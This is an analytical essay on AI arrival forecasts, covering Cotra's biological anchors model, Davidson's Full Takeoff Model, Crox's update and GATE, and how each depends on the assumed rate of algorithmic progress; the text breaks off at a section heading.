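The other uncertain input is the training requirement. Each additional OOM in the gap adds 1 / (*c* + *a*) years, which is 1.2 years if algorithmic progress is 2x per year, about one year at 3x, and 0.6 years at 10x. The same error in the requirement therefore moves the arrival date less when algorithmic progress is faster.

An error in the rate costs more the longer it has to accumulate. If σ_a is the standard deviation of the rate in OOMs a year and σ_G is the standard deviation of the requirement in OOMs, then for moderate errors the rate contributes about *T* × σ_a / (*c* + *a*) years of uncertainty and the requirement contributes σ_G / (*c* + *a*). The rate matters more when

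*T* × σ_a > σ_G

If σ_a is 0.2, uncertainty about the rate amounts to 2.3 OOMs over a wait of 11.6 years. For a forecaster who knows the requirement to within a factor of a hundred or so, the rate is then the larger source of uncertainty. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the wait at 3x is only 3.9 years and uncertainty about the rate amounts to 0.8 OOMs, so even a factor of ten uncertainty in the requirement matters more.

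By this reckoning, modest disagreements about the requirement should barely affect a forecast that starts 12 OOMs away. The Astral Codex Ten essay agrees, noting that Cotra's estimate hardly changes if she keeps only her most plausible anchor, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Sarma and colleagues write instead that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift such forecasts by decades. The formula does not support this while effective compute is growing quickly. At the growth rate of about 3.6x a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to the essay, moving the date by 20 years would take an error of 11 OOMs. Sarma and colleagues could be right about a forecast in which growth has almost stopped before AI arrives. If effective compute were growing by only 0.2 OOMs a year, each OOM in the requirement would add five years.

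Some estimates of the requirement are so uncertain that they affect the forecast more than an error in the rate would. Epoch AI based its requirement on how much text a human judge would need to read before reliably telling an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. Its 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Its central guess was that a human judge is 53 times slower than an ideal one, with a 70% chance that the factor is between about 10 and 290.

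These guesses have a large effect because a language model's prediction error falls slowly as compute grows. If a judge has to read ten times as much text to notice the difference, the model's excess prediction error must be ten times smaller, which takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute under the scaling law that Epoch AI used. Epoch AI regarded the result as an upper bound and shrank the distribution of requirements by a factor of 5/7, which reduces this to about 4.7 OOMs. Together, the two guesses then give the compute requirement a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs, before Epoch AI's further adjustment for the failure of training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP to produce transformative AI.

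At 3x a year, an uncertainty of 5 OOMs produces nearly five years of uncertainty in the arrival date, compared with 2.2 years from an uncertainty of 0.2 OOMs a year in the rate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 5.3 years. Learning the rate exactly would reduce it only to about 4.8 years.

Even in such a forecast, a mistaken central rate moves the whole distribution. In the 12-OOM example, replacing a rate of 1.3x with 3x brings the median forward by more than six years. Wide uncertainty about the requirement doesn't correct the mistake, and it makes the mistake harder to notice because a wide range of dates is more likely to include the right one.

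As AI gets closer to the requirement, uncertainty about the rate matters less relative to uncertainty about the requirement. With 1 OOM to go, a forecaster who assumes 2x a year and one who assumes 10x would disagree by only about six months. But if the requirement were uncertain by 1 OOM either way, AI might have reached it already, or might still have twice as far to go.

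## Why did the biological anchors forecast come out so late?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median arrival of transformative AI in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that this date no longer seemed plausible and that current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributed most of the gap to Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which was low. But she also limited how much algorithms could improve in total, and raising the rate without raising that limit barely changes her median date.

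### From the brain to a date

Forecasters had compared computers with brains for decades before Cotra. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. He based his predictions on the number of operations a brain performs each second. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs training to be useful, so Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take.

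In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) gave six estimates, which she called anchors, of the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is based on the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our ancestry since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

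The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and work out how much training a model that fast would need. The genome anchor gives the model as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes. The three neural network anchors give it about 3 × 10¹⁴ settings, as many as a present-day design would have at that speed. Cotra then multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons

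A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It could be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, or years for learning to manage a long project. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium-horizon anchor 1,000 to a million, and the long-horizon anchor a million to a billion (about 32 years). Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

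She then gave each anchor a probability, with the most (30%) on the medium horizon. She kept 10% for the possibility that the requirement exceeded all six, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its game-playing system AlphaStar, and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

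The last step was to estimate when a developer could afford the training. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much computation every 2.5 years, until the gain levelled off after about 6 OOMs. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining all this with her assumptions about algorithms gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

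### The algorithmic input

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. The same study reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra also knew of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six other fields, but did not examine it in detail. Her adviser Paul Christiano thought the survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

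Cotra then chose longer halving times than the 16 months she had started from. Researchers had measured progress on narrow tasks with clear scores, which large groups could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers would have to reduce the compute needed to train one by improving methods on other tasks and hoping the gains carried over. She also thought that halving the compute might require separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement.

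The table shows what she assumed for each anchor. The last column shows when algorithms would reach her ceiling on total gains if they improved from 2020 at the rate she assumed.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Ceiling on gains | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2040 |
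| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2047 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2053 |

These halving times mean that algorithmic efficiency improves by 1.2x to 1.4x a year, compared with 1.7x for the image classifiers. Cotra wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the four main parts of her model. She expected many readers to want to change her figures, some of them to faster rates.

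Alexander attributes the error to measuring progress on matching AlexNet's 2012 score, which was an easy target by 2019. He argues that measured progress is faster on hard targets, such as the frontier of AI. Cotra had expected the opposite bias, because she thought researchers could aim directly at narrow tests, which would then overstate progress on a transformative model.

### Does correcting the rate fix the date?

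Alexander took his figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms improved about 1.3x a year, compared with 3.0x in Epoch AI's data. They assumed that effective compute as a whole grew 3.6x a year, compared with 10.7x in Epoch AI's data. Alexander concluded that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates.

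He would be right if the forecast only divided the compute gap by a growth rate. Closing a gap of 12 OOMs from 2020 takes until 2042 at the original combined rate of 3.6x a year and until 2032 at the corrected rate of 10.7x. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives 8.3x a year and an arrival in 2033. Correcting only the growth of physical compute, from 2.8x to 3.6x a year, gives 2038.

But even with the uncorrected figures, the division gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. The rest of the delay comes from parts of her model that the division leaves out. Her spending and price assumptions for the years after 2025 make physical compute grow only 1.9x a year. With algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year, effective compute grows about 2.4x a year, well below the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison. The ceilings in her model also add to the delay.

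A simplified version of her model shows the effect of the ceilings. It uses only the median requirement for each anchor and starts from a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what $1 billion would buy in 2025 at her prices. Spending reaches 1% of US GDP in about 2042, and after that physical compute grows only 1.4x a year. The table gives the year each anchor's requirement becomes affordable.

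| Anchor | Cotra's inputs | Algorithms at 3x, ceilings kept | Algorithms at 3x, no ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | before 2025 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2039 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2078 | 2041 |

For the medium-horizon anchor, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.4x to 3x per year while keeping the ceiling leaves the date at 2044, because algorithmic savings reach the 3-OOM ceiling well before then at either rate. Removing the ceiling while keeping Cotra's rate brings the date forward by only two years, to 2042. Making both changes brings it forward by twelve years, to 2032.

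Faster algorithmic progress would also barely move her overall median of 2052. At the rates she assumes, algorithms already reach the ceiling by 2050 for every anchor except evolution, which is close to it. Faster progress would, however, make arrival in the 2030s more likely.

Alexander's claim therefore holds only if correcting the algorithmic input includes lifting the ceilings. Anyone who accepts a rate of 3x a year has good reason to lift them. Progress at that rate since 2020 would have passed 2 OOMs in 2024 and 3 OOMs in 2026, exceeding the ceilings for four of the six anchors. At 2x a year, six years of progress come to 1.8 OOMs, so all of Cotra's ceilings could still be right.

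Without ceilings, the medium-horizon anchor arrives in 2036 if algorithmic progress is 2x a year, 2032 at 3x, 2029 at 6x and 2027 at 10x. Correcting physical compute as well moves the 3x date only from 2032 to 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he reran Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's figures.

Cotra's choice of a rate slower than the measured one explains little of the delay. If she had kept the 16-month halving time and removed the ceilings, the medium-horizon anchor's forecast would have been 2039 instead of 2042. Most of the error in the rate came from the study she relied on, the only one of its kind on machine learning that she knew of.

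### Single values and decisive inputs

Cotra represented the training requirement as a broad probability distribution, but used a single value for each anchor's halving time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research called the model overconfident because it treated hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers instead of distributions that change over time.

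A rough calculation shows how much a distribution over the rate of algorithmic progress might have helped. Suppose Cotra had given a 20% chance to algorithms improving 3x a year without ceilings. Anchors with 65% of the weight would then become affordable by 2032, so the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would be around 65%. Her best guess was 18%, so the combined probability would be 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 18%, or about 27%, and the median would be about five years earlier. A distribution would have given early dates more weight, but it would not have produced a median near 2030 unless she had thought fast progress likely.

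Cotra tested her assumptions by running the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the results for 2036 as 2% in the conservative run and 45% in the aggressive one. Each run changed several inputs together, so the spread could not show which one mattered most. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis would have picked out algorithmic progress. But an analysis that varied the halving time and left the ceilings alone might have missed it, because the median would hardly have moved.

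Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of 2036. Alexander credits him with seeing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, but Hobbhahn's rate was only about 1.5x to 1.7x a year, close to the measurement Cotra had started from. His date was earlier in large part because he assumed that a transformative model would need less computing power than the brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times more, and because he gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors.

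The blogger nostalgebraist argued that one or two inputs determined the model's forecast. He saw the model as an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If it did, however much computation was required would eventually become affordable. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast only briefly, as another input with little evidence behind it.

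Alexander concludes that nostalgebraist was right that the model is fragile but wrong about which input mattered. In the simplified version, nostalgebraist is also partly right about Moore's Law. After spending reaches its limit in 2042, cheaper hardware supplies nine-tenths of the growth in affordable compute, so under Cotra's inputs the long-horizon and evolution anchors depend on prices falling for decades more. If algorithms improve 3x a year with no ceilings, every anchor is reached before 2042, and later hardware prices stop mattering. Cotra's forecast depended so heavily on Moore's Law because her estimate of algorithmic progress was low.

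Forecasters who disagreed with Cotra about hardware prices and spending could also get very different dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reruns her model with inputs from superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) in a forecasting tournament. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%, so few of them can have believed both the inputs and the model.

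### Would another input have moved instead?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely determined the late date in advance. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the reader argued, she might have adjusted other inputs to keep the result sounding reasonable. The reader attributed this to the motivated reasoning that affects most people most of the time, not to deception.

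Alexander replied that looking into the model had made him believe this less. Cotra had only one relevant study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom in choosing the rate, and her other inputs had turned out more or less right. He thought the date would still have been far too late even if she had adjusted the measured rate upwards instead of downwards.

The reader pointed to Cotra's own revision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, that she thought training on short horizons was more likely to be enough, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. According to the reader, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a faster algorithmic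 rate. She attributed most of the revision to further thought and discussion, not to events.

The revision shows that the model could produce earlier dates without a faster algorithmic rate. In the simplified version, even with Cotra's original rates and ceilings, the short-horizon anchor becomes affordable in 2035, nine years before the medium-horizon one, so moving weight between them can shift the median a long way. One forecaster recalls that soon after Cotra released her spreadsheet, he changed its inputs to values he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030.

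The reader's theory depends on that freedom, but the freedom is weak evidence that Cotra used it to reach an acceptable date. Some of her choices made the forecast earlier. She gave the long-horizon anchor only 15% of the weight, although she considered it an attractive default, and gave the three anchors that required the least compute a combined 35%. In her cover note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs were not well pinned down. Holden Karnofsky, then her colleague, thought the method was more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it.

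### New paradigms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones in the three decades before then. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that he believed such late dates had controlled funding decisions.

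Alexander answered that no such shift had happened by early 2026, and that AI had improved predictably as developers added effective compute. He allowed for one break in the trend, in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, but he thought it was too small to explain Cotra's error. He wrote that Yudkowsky had still been right that transformative AI would probably come before 2050, because Yudkowsky had allowed for two routes to an early date and the existing methods turned out to be enough.

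A reply to Alexander argued that the 2024 break was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Each major OpenAI model up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. By outside estimates, GPT-5 used only a little more than twice as much as GPT-4, and much of its improvement came from reasoning.

A single change of that size makes little difference to a forecast like Cotra's. If reasoning was as big an advance as the transformer, it was equivalent to about 7x more compute, or roughly 0.85 OOMs. Cotra's model closes the gap for the medium-horizon anchor at about 0.42 OOMs a year, so reasoning would shorten the forecast by two years. If the gap closed at 10.7x a year, reasoning would shorten the forecast by ten months.

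However, several such advances would save much more, and an average rate of 3x a year already includes some of them. Yudkowsky's objection and Alexander's diagnosis overlap, because one study traced most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations. Cotra extrapolated steady gains on one kind of image classifier, which left little room for another advance like the transformer.

The critic's reply also defended Yudkowsky's distrust of the anchors. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, but this did not reassure the critic. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly offset each other. An irrelevant input can be off by any amount, and the computation performed by ancient worms may have nothing to do with the computation needed to train an AI. The critic saw little reason to trust the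 other results of a method that could produce that anchor.

We can use current models to test the anchors that require the least compute, but the result depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency has improved 2x a year since 2020, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to using 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still below the lifetime anchor's median. At 3x a year, it is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above that median. At 10x, it is equivalent to 10³² FLOP, which is above the short-horizon anchor's median too.

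## What changes when AI itself speeds up algorithmic progress?

Cotra's biological anchors model fixes its halving times in advance, so even an AI that did half of all research work would not speed up research in the model. Davidson dropped this assumption in his 2023 simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation combines Cotra's framework with earlier economic models of automation. In Davidson's comparison, its median arrival date is 2043, ten years earlier than that of Cotra's model, although both use the same distribution of training requirements.

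### From compute to tasks and back

Davidson divides cognitive work into many small tasks and weights each by what people earned from doing it in 2020. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI able to do all of them would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and training one able to do 20% of them would take 10³² FLOP. He calls this difference of 4 orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. His model interpolates between the two points to estimate how many tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute.

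The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks AI could take over, given the computation available to run it. That share determines how much research AI and people do together, and the research improves algorithms and chips. The economy also grows, which leaves more money for the next training run. Davidson assumes that investment speeds up sharply once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up".

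If AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *x*). Automating half of the tasks therefore at least doubles the work done. AI can also do its own tasks in much greater volume than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain from this. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the maximum speed-up is 1 / (1 − *x*)³, so automating half of the tasks makes research 2 to 8 times faster.

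In Davidson's model, automation more than halves the length of takeoff. Going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years with rising human investment alone, and about 5 years when automation is included.

### A growth law in which ideas get harder to find

The model describes software progress with a law that economists use for research in general:

*S* = *k* × *Q*ʳ

Here *S* is software efficiency, meaning how much effective compute each physical FLOP provides. *Q* is cumulative research input, or all the research done so far, which Davidson measures in inflation-adjusted dollars. The exponent *r* is the returns to software research, and *k* is a constant that sets the starting level. In terms of growth rates, the law becomes

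growth rate of *S* = *r* × growth rate of *Q*

Ideas get harder to find in the sense that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If *r* is 1.25, that factor is 1.74, and the eleventh doubling takes 256 times as much research as the first. If *r* is 2.5, the eleventh takes 16 times as much.

To estimate *r* in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 52% a year. For research input, he uses an estimate, based on the number of people publishing papers, that spending on computer vision research grew 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 2.5. He then halves this to 1.25, mainly because Cotra had assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be about half as fast as progress on image classifiers.

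After wake-up, Davidson expects research input to grow 25% a year, so software efficiency grows 1.25 × 25%, or about 31%. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 2.2 years, or grows 1.4x a year, before any help from AI. He acknowledged having little evidence for these numbers, and noted that research input in language processing seemed to have grown 36% a year. Combined with the same measure of progress, that would give a lower *r*.

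In the model, the rate of algorithmic progress is therefore the product of *r* and the growth rate of research input, so different pairs of values can give the same rate. For example, a rate of 3x a year could come from an *r* of 1.25 with research input growing 2.4x a year, or from an *r* of 2.5 with input growing about 1.6x. Both cases match today's rate, but if AI then doubled cumulative research input, software efficiency would rise 2.4-fold in the first and 5.7-fold in the second.

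### The rate as a starting speed

Once AI contributes to research, the wait is no longer a gap divided by a constant speed, because automation multiplies the starting rate.

As a simplified example, take the 12-OOM gap used earlier, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year, and suppose AI starts to help only in the last 4 OOMs. It can automate 20% of research at the start of the first of these, and 40%, 60% and 80% at the start of the next three. With the one of Davidson's two formulas that gives the smaller speedup, algorithmic progress then runs 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5 times as fast as it did before AI helped.

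| Annual multiplier before AI helps | Years to close 12 OOMs, constant rate | Years to close 12 OOMs, AI helping | Last 4 OOMs, constant rate | Last 4 OOMs, AI helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 14.0 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 3x | 11.6 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 6x | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10x | 7.7 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

When AI speeds up algorithmic progress, forecasters who assume rates of 2x and 10x disagree about the arrival date by 5.9 years, compared with 6.3 years without AI's help. An error in the rate shifts the forecast by slightly fewer years because the final period before arrival is short at either rate.

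When AI speeds up algorithmic research, an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress has a larger relative effect on how long the last OOMs of effective compute take. The last 4 OOMs take 1.8 times as long at 2x a year as at 10x a year without AI help, and 2.2 times as long with it. If the rate is 3x a year before automation starts, algorithms supply 46% of the growth in effective compute at that point and 81% in the last OOM, because in this example AI speeds up algorithmic research but not chip purchases. A 1% error in the rate therefore changes the time the last OOM takes by about 0.8%, instead of 0.46% without AI help.

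The example leaves out diminishing returns. In Davidson's model, a burst of AI research uses up the easier ideas, and this slows progress more when *r* is low. For a given record of research spending, a lower measured rate of algorithmic progress also implies a lower *r*. Including diminishing returns would therefore make the slow forecasts even slower and the spread wider than in the table.

### The Monte Carlo analysis

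Epoch AI programmed the model and ran it 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each input had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, with half of the draws above the best guess and half below. Davidson built in correlations between inputs, so a run with a low training requirement, for example, also tended to have a smaller gap. The team redrew inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research.

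They repeated the exercise with a lower distribution of training requirements, whose median was about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10³⁶ | Full automation, median requirement 10³¹ | Takeoff, median requirement 10³⁶ | Takeoff, median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
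| 80% | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

The takeoff lengths cover only runs that reached full automation before 2100.

These ranges understate how much algorithmic progress could matter. Davidson let *r* vary between 0.8 and 5, but with research input growing at the 20% a year he assumed before wake-up, that gives initial rates of algorithmic progress of only 1.2x to 2.7x a year. A run could start higher only if it also sampled faster growth in research input. Of the four reference rates, only 2x is well inside this range.

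### How much the software inputs matter

Davidson also varied one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at his best guess. For the length of takeoff, he ranked the most important inputs as follows:

1. The training requirement for full automation
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. Software returns (*r*)
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
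6. How much the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

The parallel-research penalty arises because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles a year's progress. Davidson points out that historical data cannot separate this penalty from *r*, because a stronger penalty requires a higher *r* to explain the same past progress. Since he held *r* fixed while varying the penalty, part of the influence attributed to the penalty comes from the algorithmic rate, and software returns should probably rank higher than fourth.

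Davidson estimates that raising *r* from 1.25 to 2.5, the value the data had suggested, makes full automation arrive about 3 years earlier. He also estimates that a more aggressive assumption than his doubling time of 2.5 years would make it arrive 2 to 5 years earlier and make takeoff faster. Lowering the median training requirement by 5 OOMs made the median date almost ten years earlier, so doubling *r* has about the same effect as lowering the requirement by 1.5 OOMs.

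Faster software progress shortens both the time until full automation and the takeoff. For a fixed training requirement, a wider FLOP gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier. An input can therefore have a large effect on one result and a modest effect on the other, so timelines and takeoff need separate rankings of inputs.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes its own analysis as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers explained that the main weakness of such an analysis is that varying one input while the rest stay at their defaults can mislead if its effect depends on those defaults. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over all plausible values of the others, and measuring how pairs of inputs interact.

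This objection applies strongly to the rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate's effect on the date depends on the training requirement. Crox's update of the model shows how large that interaction can be.

### Crox's update

In 2025, Crox changed two parts of the model and reported the result of each change alone and of both together.

| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | 2040 |
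| Epoch AI's trends in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| New estimate of how much AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

For the trends, Crox used Epoch AI's estimates that the physical compute of training runs grew 4x to 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x. Together these imply that effective compute grew about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in the original. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post about his report, Davidson had guessed that growth would probably exceed 5x a year once AI could automate 20% of tasks. By Epoch AI's figures, growth was already more than twice that, with little help from AI.

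This change combines compute and algorithms, so the higher algorithmic rate explains only part of the gain of about five years. Total growth rises by 0.68 OOMs a year, of which algorithms account for 0.36 (from about 1.3x to 3x) and compute for the rest. If the years divide in roughly the same proportion, the higher algorithmic rate brings the date forward by a little under three years, close to Davidson's own estimate for doubling *r*.

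To reach algorithmic progress of 3x a year, Crox kept *r* at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4x a year. This was the cautious choice, because raising *r* instead would have given the same starting rate but a larger speedup once AI joined the research.

Crox also lowered the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that the best of them had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, relative to 2022 algorithms. He combined these estimates with Davidson's view that the gap from 1% to 100% automation was about 6 orders of magnitude.

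An error in the rate has little effect on this second estimate, because Crox measured the remaining distance from the abilities of 2024 systems. That distance is about 5.3 OOMs, however fast algorithms improved before then.

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by less than the sum of their separate effects. The faster trends bring it forward by about five years under the original requirement but only about three under the lower one, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters less to a forecaster who accepts Crox's estimate of current automation than to one who keeps Davidson's.

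The share of AI research that the 2024 systems could automate is a judgement, though. Crox thought any figure from 1% to 10% was defensible and based two further scenarios on those figures.

In the aggressive scenario, 2024 systems could automate 10% of research tasks, the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and compute and algorithms keep growing at their recent rates. AI then automates every task by the end of 2026, a date that proved too early. Crox thought the world would look most like this scenario if algorithmic progress sped up from 3x to 10x a year.

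In the conservative scenario, 2024 systems could automate 1%, the gap is 8 OOMs, and algorithms improve only 1.5x a year. Full automation comes around 2035 or 2036. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2035, physical compute adds only 3 OOMs and algorithms add about 2. At 3x a year, algorithms would have added almost 6. The late date is therefore due in large part to the assumption of slower algorithmic progress, and not only to the harder tasks.

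Crox calculated these scenarios in a spreadsheet with preset growth rates. He included AI's effect on research only for roughly the last year before full automation, because he judged that AI would contribute little before then. Each scenario changes several inputs at once, as Cotra's conservative and aggressive runs do.

### GATE

Epoch AI later built an economic model of AI automation, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025). Like Davidson's model, it links compute and algorithms to automation, and automation to research and economic growth. It differs most in how it treats investment. Davidson assumed rates of spending growth before and after wake-up, and listed this as a limitation. In GATE, spending depends on the returns investors expect, and adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly.

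The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with median inputs, gives full automation in 2034. Crox gets the same date using only Epoch AI's trends, but the agreement is weak confirmation because GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both derive their training requirements from the biological anchors method, and Epoch AI supplied the trend data for Crox's run.

In GATE, an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress also affects the forecast date through investment. Better algorithms raise what an owner can earn from a given stock of chips, so a forecaster who overestimates the rate would probably overestimate spending on chips too. In Davidson's model, a faster rate raises investment mainly by bringing wake-up and economic growth forward.

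### How much depends on the model's structure

Changing a model's inputs cannot reveal an error in its equations. Davidson's reviewer questioned the assumption that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at any scale. The evidence is a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.197 versus 0.167 for the LSTM, so its compute advantage grows with the 0.18 power of compute.

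The reviewer calculated that an advance like the transformer would be worth about 150 times more in a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP than in one of 10²⁴. By the same calculation, with three such advances the model's estimate of algorithmic gains could be several million times too low.

This overstates the problem, because 10³⁶ FLOP is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms would shrink the physical training run. If they provided half of the 12 OOMs, the run would use 10³⁰ FLOP. One such advance would then give an extra gain of about 12-fold, and three would give about 1,700-fold. A 12-fold gain is 1.1 OOMs, or roughly one year of progress if compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. The correction is still large, and it brings the date forward.

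Another critic found a problem in the model's code. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, while the requirement for automating 20% of tasks stayed the same, the date of wake-up should not change. But in the model, wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier.

This happens because of how the code spaces out the easiest tasks. It divides the gap between 20% and 100% automation into seven equal steps in OOMs and uses the same step size below 20%. 10% automation is one and a half steps below the 20% level, and 5% is two and a half steps below it. When the gap grows from 4 to 7 OOMs, each step grows from 0.57 to 1 OOM, and the requirement for 6% automation falls by about 1 OOM. With effective compute growing 2.5x a year, as in the original model, 1 OOM takes 2.5 years, which matches the critic's result.

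When the critic rewrote the code so that the easy tasks no longer depended on the gap, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of doubling *r* on Davidson's arrival date. The effect on wake-up depends on the rate of progress. At the 12x a year that Crox used, 1 OOM takes 11 months, so the same flaw would move wake-up by less than a year.

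## Do forecasts built on capability trends avoid the problem?

Some forecasters extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do until it reaches the level they choose to mark a milestone, rather than estimating the training requirement from the human brain. In the simplest version of this method, the rate of algorithmic progress does not affect the forecast date.

Forecasts built on capability trends usually predict when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. They usually extrapolate the growth of time horizons, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures on software tasks. METR fits a curve to an AI's success rate on tasks that take people different lengths of time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

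### How the rate cancels out

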